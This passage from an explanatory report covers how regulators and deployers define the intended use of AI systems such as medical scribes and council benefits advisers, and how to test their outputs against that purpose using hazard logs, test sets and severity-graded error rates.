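By contrast, the manufacturer in example 6 describes its scribe as administrative and states that it offers no clinical suggestions, but also advertises a feature that generates "insights", including possible diagnoses and treatments. The screen displays a warning that the feature does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The MHRA still treats the product as a medical device, because the manufacturer has built and promoted a diagnostic feature.

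The consequences depend on the device's risk class. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that a product in Class I, the lowest, meets the rules, but an approved body must certify products in Class IIa or above. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in Class IIa, and under MHRA guidance this can include software whose maker claims it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. The slogan in example 7 might therefore mean that a product that would otherwise need no device registration has to be certified by an approved body, though the MHRA does not assign a class to that example.

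Treating the two identical scribes differently makes some sense. A doctor who thinks a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more than a doctor who sees it as a typed record. The manufacturer also chose to make a medical claim, and patients are entitled to expect evidence for it. But the claim does not change the software's errors. If the scribe leaves out an allergy, the next doctor to read the note may prescribe the wrong drug, however the manufacturer described the product.

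The MHRA gives disclaimers little weight. A statement such as "not for diagnosis" does not keep a product outside the device rules if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. To reduce risk, the agency generally expects manufacturers to change the design first, then add other protective measures, and only then consider warnings, which it ranks as the weakest option. If a scribe built on a general model has a box where users can type any question, removing the box would do more to stop users from seeking diagnoses than putting a notice beside it.

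Unexpected output does not automatically give a product a new intended purpose. If an AI scribe's summary includes a made-up diagnosis, or a doctor gets it to suggest one, the MHRA does not regard the product as a medical device for that reason alone. But it expects manufacturers to design their products to behave consistently with the stated purpose, and to check again whether the medical device rules apply whenever they change the product.

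However, the guidance does not cover the use of scribes that fall outside the device rules. In a letter to health service leaders the same day (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026), the NHS and the MHRA left much of this to hospitals and other NHS organisations. Staff must review and approve what a scribe writes before anyone relies on it for care. Boards should make sure that staff are trained, that someone checks whether new features change a product's legal status, and that contracts let the organisation deal with the supplier's updates to the model.

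### Whether claims or functions should count

The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objected to the guidance. It pointed out that suppliers had previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS's registry of scribe suppliers. Its main argument is that software has to select what is important enough to include in a summary, and it calls such tools "inference machines" because those selections can influence a clinician's decisions. It fears that regulators will treat similar products differently because of their marketing, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

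The college has a strong point about selection, because a reviewer may miss an omission more easily than a false sentence. The MHRA nevertheless classifies transcripts and summaries the same way. It is less certain that the old requirement gave patients much protection, since Class I manufacturers certify their own products. However, products that leave the device rules are also no longer subject to their requirements for monitoring after sale.

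techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the guidance. techUK, which represents technology companies, argues that most scribes on the market are administrative tools and that treating them as medical devices was always a cautious, temporary position. It objects to placing identical requirements on a scribe and on software that reads diagnostic scans. British law does not quite do that, since it already has separate risk classes, but registration can still be a burden for a small company.

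techUK also notes that hospitals remain free to require medical device status when they buy a scribe. This is a real safeguard for a large hospital trust with specialist buyers. A smaller organisation may lack the expertise to set such a requirement or the bargaining power to insist on it, and many organisations would have to examine the same products separately.

Before the guidance appeared, the MHRA had sought opinions through its AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies work through difficult cases using real products. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives met on 5 February 2026 to discuss TORTUS, an AI scribe that its maker had declared a Class I device, and Nu, a health coach that its maker, Numan, presented as a wellness tool. Numan planned to let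 Nu explain users' blood test results.

The delegates felt that a product's actual function and the resulting risks should ultimately decide whether it is a medical device. They considered stated intentions and simple disclaimers insufficient. These were views expressed at a workshop, not MHRA policy. The July guidance reflects their doubts about disclaimers, but it still allows two products with the same function to be classified differently because of a marketing claim.

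A test of actual function would remove that anomaly, but it is hard to apply to a product built on a general model. An ordinary office chatbot can suggest diagnoses if someone asks, so a test that counted every capability would make nearly all such products medical devices. A workable test would have to focus on the functions a manufacturer builds into its product, shows to users or knows people regularly use. The MHRA's treatment of example 6 comes close to this, because the manufacturer had designed and displayed the diagnostic feature.

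The delegates' attempt to draw a boundary shows how difficult it is. They thought "You have this disease" was likely to make a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user, but a frightened patient could act on either sentence. Under the MHRA's existing guidance, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is not a professional, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the word "may" to keep a product from being treated as a medical device.

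The delegates also recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would make the boundary clearer, but it would deny people many good answers from current models, and advice is hard to separate from general information. The delegates recognised a related problem, that strict limits on specialist products might lead patients to ask a general chatbot instead. More modestly, they suggested that a company whose product is near the boundary publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the company prevents new functions from creeping in. A hospital could at least compare this statement with what the product does.

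The British position may change. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists the scope of intended purpose among the critical, unresolved problems identified in the programme's pilot. In September 2026, the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility, with contracts that record what each side will do to control risks. In October, the UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* accepted all 44.

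### American rules on use and intention

The American government's rules for its own agencies classify AI by its use. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include decisions about access to government benefits, employment, housing and healthcare.

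An agency could therefore have different duties for two uses of the same chatbot. Drafting a staff newsletter would not be high-impact, while assessing disability claims would be, regardless of how the supplier describes the product. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

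This approach suits general-purpose systems because the organisation that chose the task has to justify it. A use can still be labelled high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But the agency classifies its own uses, and "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a caseworker decides a claim after reading only an AI summary of the claimant's file, the summary may have determined the outcome even though it contained no recommendation. The Department of Veterans Affairs has faced similar questions about general chat tools in clinical work. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have covered New York City's chatbot.

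The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases a medical product's intended use on the maker's intention, but looks beyond the labelling for evidence of it. Its regulation refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show this intent. Since 2021 the regulation has made clear that a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in an unapproved way is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use.

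Congress has also placed some software outside the FDA's device rules, including much administrative software. Software that makes recommendations to health professionals can also be excluded if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, further relaxing its approach to some tools that give a professional a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

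As a result, an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and shows its reasons might fall outside the American device rules but count as a medical device in Britain. The American exclusion depends on the doctor being able to check the reasons, so the quality of human review matters here too. The exclusion does not cover software that makes the same recommendations directly to patients.

### Foreseeable use after someone is hurt

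Rules on intended purpose mostly determine what a manufacturer has to do before selling a product. Liability law deals with harm the product causes afterwards, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives foreseeable use a larger role. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

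A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, but also its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the needs of the group the manufacturer intended it for. The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and give children's behaviour as an example. They also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

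Suppose a company sells a chatbot bear for three-year-olds with a note telling parents to keep conversations under ten minutes. A child talks to the bear for an hour, its filter fails, and the child is burned following its instructions for lighting a match. The company could hardly argue that long conversations were outside the bear's intended purpose, because a small child's attachment to a talking toy is easy to foresee. Nor could it use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured child.

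A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it back on the market, can also be liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to a contractor that retrains an existing chatbot for a new job, although courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect or a causal link, which should help people who cannot inspect a model. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination on its own, so the Irish resident who loses housing support and the applicant whom a chatbot ranks last would have to claim under other laws.

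## How a deployer defines intended use

A contractor that sells an AI benefits adviser to fifty councils needs a description that suits them all, such as "an AI assistant that helps residents with benefits". That may be enough for a lawyer to classify the product, but a council cannot test the system against it. Helping a resident could mean explaining a rule, working out what the council owes her or filling in her claim, and a system that explains rules well might fill in claims badly. Each council therefore needs its own *intended use statement*, a written account of who will use the system, for what purposes and under what conditions, and which uses the council excludes.

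The statement is precise enough if two caseworkers who read the same conversation would agree on whether the adviser should have handled the question and whether it did so properly.

### What the statement has to settle

Suppose the council starts from "we want an assistant for benefits". To turn this into something testable, it has to make the following decisions.

| Part | What the council decides | Why it matters |
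|---|---|---|
| Function | The task, in a verb staff can observe, such as "explain" or "calculate" | Testers need to know what counts as a correct answer |
| Users | Who asks the questions and how much they already know | A caseworker notices errors that a first-time claimant misses |
| People affected | Who else gains or loses from an answer | They may never see the conversation |
| Inputs and languages | What users may type or upload, and in which languages | Good results in English show little about Polish |
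| Place in the workflow | What happens before and after a reply | An error does less harm if a later step catches it |
| What the output may decide | Which decisions may rest on a reply | More serious decisions need stronger evidence |
| Excluded uses | Which foreseeable uses it rules out | Someone has to block or forbid them |
| Fallback | When a person takes over, and who that is | A referral is useless if nobody answers |
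| Conditions for stopping | Who switches the adviser off, and on what signs | Staff may otherwise argue about it while residents get wrong answers |

The council chooses "explain the rules and how to claim" as the adviser's function and leaves calculation to its existing form. This makes the adviser easier to test, because each explanation should match a published rule.

The council will find it harder to settle what the output may decide. The adviser can in effect decide a case without any formal power to do so, even though a caseworker assesses every claim. A resident who reads that her income is too high will probably not apply, so no caseworker will see her case. A better rule than "the output decides nothing" is that the adviser may show a resident the income limit and invite her to apply, but may never tell her that she does not qualify. Testers can check this rule in any conversation.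 It will bring in some hopeless claims, which take up caseworkers' time, but the council can at least count them.

Exclusions also need someone to enforce them. A filter can block a question about football, but it can't easily stop a caseworker from pasting a claimant's letter into the public website and asking whether to refuse the claim. The council has to forbid that in its staff rules, and should find out what help the caseworker was looking for.

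### From a worry to an indicator

Caseworkers, receptionists and claimants know much of what the statement of intended use should include, but they may never have written it down. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to collect this knowledge before anyone chooses a test. The method turns people's concerns into *constructs*, which are concepts, such as over-reliance, that evaluators can't observe directly but can measure through indicators.

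The method's inputs are facts about the deployment, including the system's purpose, foreseeable variants of that use, who makes decisions, who will use the system, whom it may affect, the organisation's constraints and habits, existing documents and logs, and any legal duties.

The team then gathers concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and document review, groups them, and defines them as constructs. Finally, it works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people are worried about, and what an observer would see if that happened. A language model can help extract requirements from policies and logs, but Holmes and colleagues expect that the team will usually have to ask people directly about informal workarounds and time pressure.

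The main output is a document called a Context Brief, which records the people involved, likely uses, decision points, main uncertainties and evidence needed. It also links each concern to a construct and possible indicators, and separates questions that can be answered by testing the system's output from those that require watching people use it.

The worked example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that hires controllers across 20 regions. It plans to use a purchased tool that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that answers personnel staff's questions about the applicants. One question is, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" Others are whether staff are losing skills, whether the tool shifts liability onto frontline workers, and who benefits while others take on new risks.

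Holmes and colleagues assign the worry about rework to the construct "productivity" but give no indicator for it. One possible indicator is the total staff time spent on each vacancy, including checking and correcting the tool's output, compared across similar vacancies filled with and without the tool. The operator should measure those hours instead of asking staff to estimate them, since staff may misjudge the saving, as METR's programmers did.

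"Productivity" is also broader than the original worry. Personnel staff might produce shortlists faster while the managers who interview the candidates spend longer rejecting unsuitable ones. A measure limited to the personnel department would show a gain, so the operator has to count the managers' time too.

The sample brief is more concrete about over-reliance. It describes a growing habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates, heavy time pressure, and chatbot summaries that may influence how staff see an applicant. It lists the evidence the operator needs, including how often and in which direction staff override the ranking, whether they read the summary before the application, and whether anyone records the overrides. Without that record, the operator could not calculate an override rate. The brief also raises the possibility that the tool selects for the wrong skills, because a controller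 has to manage disruption on the railway and the ranking may not reflect that ability.

The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real organisations with ordinary limits on time, staff and money. They also warn that many organisations lack the necessary skills, that their documents may be out of date, and that internal politics can affect what people will put on record. The method is sensible, but their paper does not demonstrate its benefits. A council that tries it could keep the brief and later compare it with the problems that appeared.

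A caseworker might worry that residents who use the benefits adviser will still phone to check its answers. The construct could be "avoidable repeat contact", and the indicator could be the share of users who call about the same payment within two weeks. The council would have to exclude calls that the adviser recommended, because otherwise a good referral would count as a failure.

An indicator still needs a criterion, the value that separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. Only 213, about 27%, came with an explicit criterion, and few of those came with any discussion of where to set it. The review covers papers collected up to February 2024, so newer measures may be better. But the right criterion depends on the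 use, so a council that borrows a published measure should expect to set its own.

### Drawing the boundary

*AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers defining use. An organisation documents the intended purposes, the types of users and their expectations, the setting, the relevant laws and the scope of the application. It also records the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will use and oversee the output, and the risks of components from other companies. It should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision.

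Map overlaps heavily with context specification. NIST mostly lists what an organisation should understand and document, while Holmes and colleagues concentrate on how to find it out. NIST also gives more attention to whether the expected benefits justify the financial costs and other downsides. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, whose diagram shows the same four functions.

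NIST's *Map*, the guidance that accompanies the framework, advises organisations to review "off-label" uses, a term borrowed from prescribing medicines for unapproved purposes. It also recommends considering a narrower scope. An open-ended public chatbot has many risks that are hard to map because the questions and circumstances vary so much. A chatbot that leads people through fixed steps with prewritten replies is easier to assess.

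Automated driving offers a more exact way to describe a boundary. Engineers define a vehicle's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, which might include certain roads, a maximum speed, daylight and no heavy snow. The definition is useful because the engineers also have to decide how the vehicle will detect that it is leaving those conditions and what it will do next, such as handing control to a driver or stopping safely.

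The council can describe its adviser in the same way. The adviser's domain might be typed questions in English or Polish about three payments, under rules that staff have checked since the last change. If a question fell outside that domain, the adviser would refer the resident to a caseworker.

Unlike a car, which can measure its speed and compare its position with a map, the adviser often has to infer from a few words whether a case is outside its domain. "My son is back" could mean that a child has come home from a school trip or that an adult who earns a wage has moved in. The council can make these cases easier to detect by having the website first ask a few fixed questions, including how many adults live in the household. It can also use ordinary software, rather than the model, to check the date on each rule.

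### Hazard analysis

The adviser can still cause harm inside the boundary set for its use. English health organisations have a process for looking for such harm before they introduce software. The DCB0129 standard covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the product. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer analyses the risks and passes its findings to the health organisation, which can request them before introducing the software.

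The deployer then does its own analysis, since the manufacturer cannot know how every ward works. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and prepare a hazard log, a safety case and a monitoring plan. The hazard log is a working list of what could go wrong and what the organisation is doing about it. The safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

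Rismani and colleagues use a distinction from safety engineering that is useful for writing such a log. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, and the *harm* is what a person then experiences. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "If this were diabetes, we would start you on tablets," and the AI scribe records a diagnosis of diabetes. NHS England gives mistaking a hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis as an example of a serious error. The false entry is the hazard, and the harm might be an unnecessary prescription months later. Separating the two helps the hospital see where it can intervene. It could restrict how the scribe records diagnoses, show the doctor the matching passage of the transcript, or require a second check before anyone prescribes from a new entry.

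The guidance also covers hazards that come with general-purpose models. A doctor who types an instruction into a scribe's free-text box may unintentionally get output beyond the product's intended purpose, and staff may use tools their organisation has not approved. NHS England wrote the guidance before the MHRA's July 2026 decision on which scribes are medical devices, so the passages on legal status are out of date, but the advice on hazards does not depend on them.

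The two standards may also change. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), a status page last updated in July 2026, DCB0160 was still active and a consultation on improving both standards would close on 11 September. DCB0160 covers health and adult social care, so a benefits team would be using its method voluntarily. The method suits the team well because it requires someone to write down how a plausible sentence on a screen could cost a family money.

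### What the deployer needs from the provider

The council cannot complete its analysis alone, because the contractor knows things about the product that the council doesn't. NHS England suggests that buyers ask a supplier for evidence of accuracy, including error and omission rates measured with the kind of people who will use the product. They should also ask how the supplier detects, reports and manages serious incidents, and request its safety case.

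For the benefits adviser, the council should also ask which model and version the contractor uses, how much notice it will give before changing them, which languages it has tested, and what its filters block by mistake. An accuracy figure is of little use without the test questions. If the contractor's own staff wrote the 200 questions used to test the adviser, the results tell the council little about how well it answers residents who write "got laid off, what now?"

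*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* proposes a wider exchange of information. It calls an organisation that makes a general-purpose model available to others a "provider", and one that builds the model into an application a "deployer". By those definitions, the contractor is a deployer, even though it provides the finished adviser.

The paper recommends that model providers study how their development choices affect fairness later, and disclose whom they supply. Deployers should disclose which social groups use the system, what it is for, whether anyone has modified the model, and how the system stores and personalises conversations. For example, an AI benefits adviser that remembers earlier conversations might base its answers on a claimant's old household, counting a partner who has since left.

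These fairness recommendations are mostly meant for researchers, auditors and regulators, but they also suggest what a buyer should ask for first. The paper does not currently call for disclosure of a model's original training data or fine-tuning strategies, partly because companies often treat these as trade secrets and partly because researchers do not yet know how to interpret them well. The council would learn more from a table of errors by language than from a description of the model's training data. It should still insist on seeing the adviser's instructions and retrieved documents, because its own staff can judge whether those are correct.

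The council needs to take more care with information about residents. It has to know who belongs to which group to compare error rates, but according to the paper, sharing such details can put some people at risk, including non-citizens. The council could recruit volunteers for a separate test instead of asking every claimant about nationality.

The council should also attach its intended use statement to the contract, so that the contractor knows the particular purpose, including serving Polish speakers and first-time claimants. If the contractor cannot answer a question because the model company has not told it, the council should record the answer as unknown.

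### The cost of too narrow a scope

A narrow scope makes a system easier to test, but residents' problems often involve more than one department. Someone who has lost her job may ask in one sentence about council tax, rent and Universal Credit, a payment that central government runs. A system limited to the council's own payments might refuse the whole question. New York's chatbot, for example, turned away the public's questions about city services as off topic.

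People who get a refusal may well ask an unrestricted chatbot instead. Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions a month, and a broad version of the adviser answers them all, getting 4% wrong. A narrow version answers 600, getting 2% wrong, and refuses the other 400. Residents then take half of the refused questions to a general chatbot, which gets 15% wrong because it lacks the council's local rules.

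| | Broad adviser | Narrow adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the adviser | 40 | 12 |
| Wrong answers from a general chatbot | 0 | 30 |
| Total wrong answers | 40 | 42 |
| Questions that neither tool answers | 0 | 200 |

The error rate in the council's records would halve, even though residents got slightly more wrong answers and 200 questions went to a telephone queue or nowhere. These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the general chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time, the narrow version would lead to 22 wrong answers, far fewer than the broad one, but would still leave 200 questions unanswered. The council therefore needs to find out where people go after a refusal, for instance by asking callers what they tried first.

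If an approved AI scribe cannot draft a referral letter, a doctor in a hurry may paste the notes into a personal chatbot account. The hospital then has no record of the use and no control over the patient's data.

The best response to an out-of-scope question is often a limited answer. The adviser can explain the council tax rule, name the government department that runs Universal Credit and link to its official page. Testers can check this reply almost as easily as a refusal, and the resident learns where to get help.

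### The finished statement

After this work, the council might write the following intended use statement:

> The benefits adviser explains the council's rules on council tax reduction, housing benefit and emergency hardship payments, and how to claim them. Adult residents, and charity workers helping them, type questions in English or Polish on the council's website. Its answers can also affect others in the resident's household. It answers only from documents the benefits team has checked, and links to the rule it used. People use it before filling in the ordinary claim form, and a caseworker decides every claim without seeing the conversation. It may help people prepare a claim, but it must never tell anyone that they do not qualify. A trained caseworker takes over by telephone, or calls back the next working day, if a person asks for one, faces eviction, has no money for food or has a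 question the documents do not settle. The head of benefits switches the adviser off if a rule changes before staff have updated the documents, if the caseworker service closes, or if errors exceed the council's limit.

The council excludes calculating an award, advising on immigration status or appeals, reading uploaded documents, and any use by staff to assess a claim. For payments that other bodies run, the adviser only names the responsible body and links to its website.

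The council's hazard log begins with three entries.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Possible harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser gives last year's income limit | Staff missed an old page when the rules changed | A resident does not claim money the council owes her | Software removes every document past its review date |
| The adviser explains the ordinary rule when an exception applies | The resident did not mention that her adult son had moved in | The council pays too much and later asks for it back | The website asks about the household first |
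| The adviser misses an emergency | A resident writes only that the landlord "wants the keys on Friday" | A family loses time it needed to prevent an eviction | The caseworkers' number stays on the screen throughout |

The third control works even when the model misunderstands the message. The first depends on someone setting sensible review dates, and the second depends on residents answering accurately, so the council still has to test both.

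### When not to deploy

A council can write a clear statement of intended use and still decide not to deploy the adviser. NIST advises organisations to set a level of risk above which they will not deploy a system, and to consider a "no-go" decision if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. It also recommends keeping the decision independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests, so a councillor who has already announced the adviser to the press should not make it.

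The statement can reveal a reason to stop. If the council has no trained caseworkers to take referrals, the fallback does not exist. If nobody has the job of updating the documents, the stopping conditions do not exist either. If the contractor will not disclose model changes, the council cannot know whether last month's test results still apply. The council may be able to fix each of these problems, but it should do so before residents depend on the adviser.

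NIST also suggests looking for alternatives that do not use AI. If most residents only want to know whether they might qualify for one payment, a form with eight fixed questions could give them a more reliable answer, and staff could check every path through it. A language model is more useful when people describe complicated circumstances in their own words, but errors are also hardest to notice in those cases.

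Refusing to deploy also has downsides. If callers currently wait forty minutes and many give up, an adviser that makes some mistakes might still help more people claim what the council owes them. The fair comparison is with the service residents get now, including caseworkers' mistakes.

A small pilot can settle some of these doubts, but it affects real people. NHS England limits pilots of AI scribes to four months and still requires them to follow its compliance rules. The council could begin by having caseworkers check each draft before a resident sees it, although this would show little about how residents use the adviser on their own.

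If the council decides against the adviser, it should record why and what would change its mind. If the model was not accurate enough in Polish, the council should test again when a better one appears, but a better model won't help if the council has nobody to answer the telephone.

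## Testing outputs against the purpose before deployment

Testers can check a system's outputs against its intended use statement. A council can collect the kind of questions its benefits adviser is meant to answer and count the bad replies, and a hospital that wants an AI scribe can do the same with consultations. Buyers may be tempted to skip this work because the model inside the product already has excellent scores on published tests, which are free to look up.

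### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its makers usually treat the score as evidence of a broader quality that nobody can observe directly, such as medical knowledge or reasoning. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of traits such as personality.

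*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a "clinical reasoning" test correlate as strongly with reading comprehension scores as with scores on other clinical tests, the test may mostly measure reading.

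A deployer also needs to know whether the score predicts performance in the job, and few benchmarks help much with that. For *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 |
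|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. About 12% of the benchmarks drew their questions only from datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

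The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Even so, they are too low for a buyer to assume that a benchmark was validated for a task like their own. Benchmarks still help buyers decide which models to test, since a model that fails a medical exam is unlikely to write good clinical notes.

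### Building the test set

Organisations that test working products mostly write their own test questions. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues that the safety of a model differs from the reliability of an application. A hospital tolerates fewer hallucinations than an internal helpdesk, and connecting a model to existing data and software creates more places for something to fail. The pilot therefore required an outside firm to test the application itself, which had to be live or intended for launch (AI Verify Foundation).

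AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. They mostly used data specific to the application, and many added hostile questions or simulated users to cover unusual situations. The foundation warns that no organisation starts with the right test data. It also recommends checking the steps between question and answer. If the benefits adviser gives an old income limit, for example, testers should check whether the search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one.

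The pilot records what willing organisations did, and it offers no evidence that their tests predicted failures after launch. IMDA drew on the pilot for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that also reflects comments from more than 60 companies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. Omission is not listed by name, although it can be the most common serious error for a scribe or a medical adviser.

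A hospital testing an AI scribe should start with a random sample of its own consultations, recorded with consent. If staff choose the recordings, they may well pick clear ones in which the patient describes one problem in a sensible order. A random sample is more likely to include harder cases, such as a patient who mentions chest pain only on the way out.

Researchers can also build test cases from old records. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, began with 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They selected 149 and narrowed these to 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, changing details so that nobody could recognise a patient. The cases are much closer to practice than exam questions, but they are tidier than the questions doctors originally sent, because reviewers added missing facts or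 amended the recommended care in 61% of them and kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved.

A random sample contains few of the rare cases that could do the most harm, so the hospital has to add them deliberately. For a scribe, these might include a doctor who stops a drug because of an allergy, or two drugs with similar names. The hospital should report the results for these cases separately. Suppose the scribe makes a serious error in 1 of 300 random consultations and 8 of 100 dangerous ones. The pooled rate is 9 in 400, or 2.25%, but that figure depends mostly on how many dangerous cases the hospital added. If such cases make up 1% of real consultations, the expected rate across the hospital is about 0.4%, while the rate in the dangerous consultations is still 8%.

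Test questions should also vary in details that don't affect the right answer. Wu and colleagues wrote ten altered versions of each case, for instance by adding medical history that did not change the right advice. Every model did worse on the altered versions.

The hospital should withhold most of its test cases from the supplier. Wu and colleagues published 30% of theirs and withheld the rest, then deliberately gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and much lower on the withheld ones. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same fifty cases will end up with one that suits those fifty.

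### Grading errors by severity

A test that counts every error equally gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrong drug. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classed an error in a clinical note as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

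They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, mostly to see how different prompts and procedures affected notes written by GPT-4. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript to find hallucinations, and each sentence of the transcript against the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The last row of the table shows the number of major errors divided by the number of notes, 450.

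| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A hallucination rate of 1.47% sounds small because it is measured per sentence, but doctors sign whole notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, and there were 19 major hallucinations for every 100 notes. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that tested only for invented content would have missed most of the major errors.

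These totals combine good and bad designs. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Major hallucinations rose from 4 with an earlier prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. In 25 notes, one of the two best designs had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other had two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

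The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates do not describe current scribes. All of the researchers worked for Tortus, the scribe maker whose product regulators discussed at the MHRA's workshop. They also refined their prompts by comparing results on the same transcripts, so the model's best scores may be somewhat better than it would get on new ones. The method is more useful than the rates, particularly because the team also had doctors write notes for comparison. The doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

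A hospital cannot simply take an error rate from the literature. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested a model on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. Bednarczyk, who led that review, has since worked on patient risk with Zaghir and other colleagues. Their 2026 paper, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapts failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to generated clinical text. This engineering method lists the ways a product can fail and ranks them by how much each one matters.

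Medical advice is harder to grade than a note because there is no transcript to compare it with. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across their 100 cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A system made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one. The error counted as severe only if all three doctors had given the action an extreme rating.

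Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools did best as a group, which somewhat supports OpenEvidence's side of the dispute over specialist products. These figures come from the mid-2026 version of the study, and the leading companies have released stronger models since. Wu and colleagues also warn that their rates do not measure harm to real patients. The scoring was strict about advice that a system implied but did not state, and a doctor might fill in such a gap.

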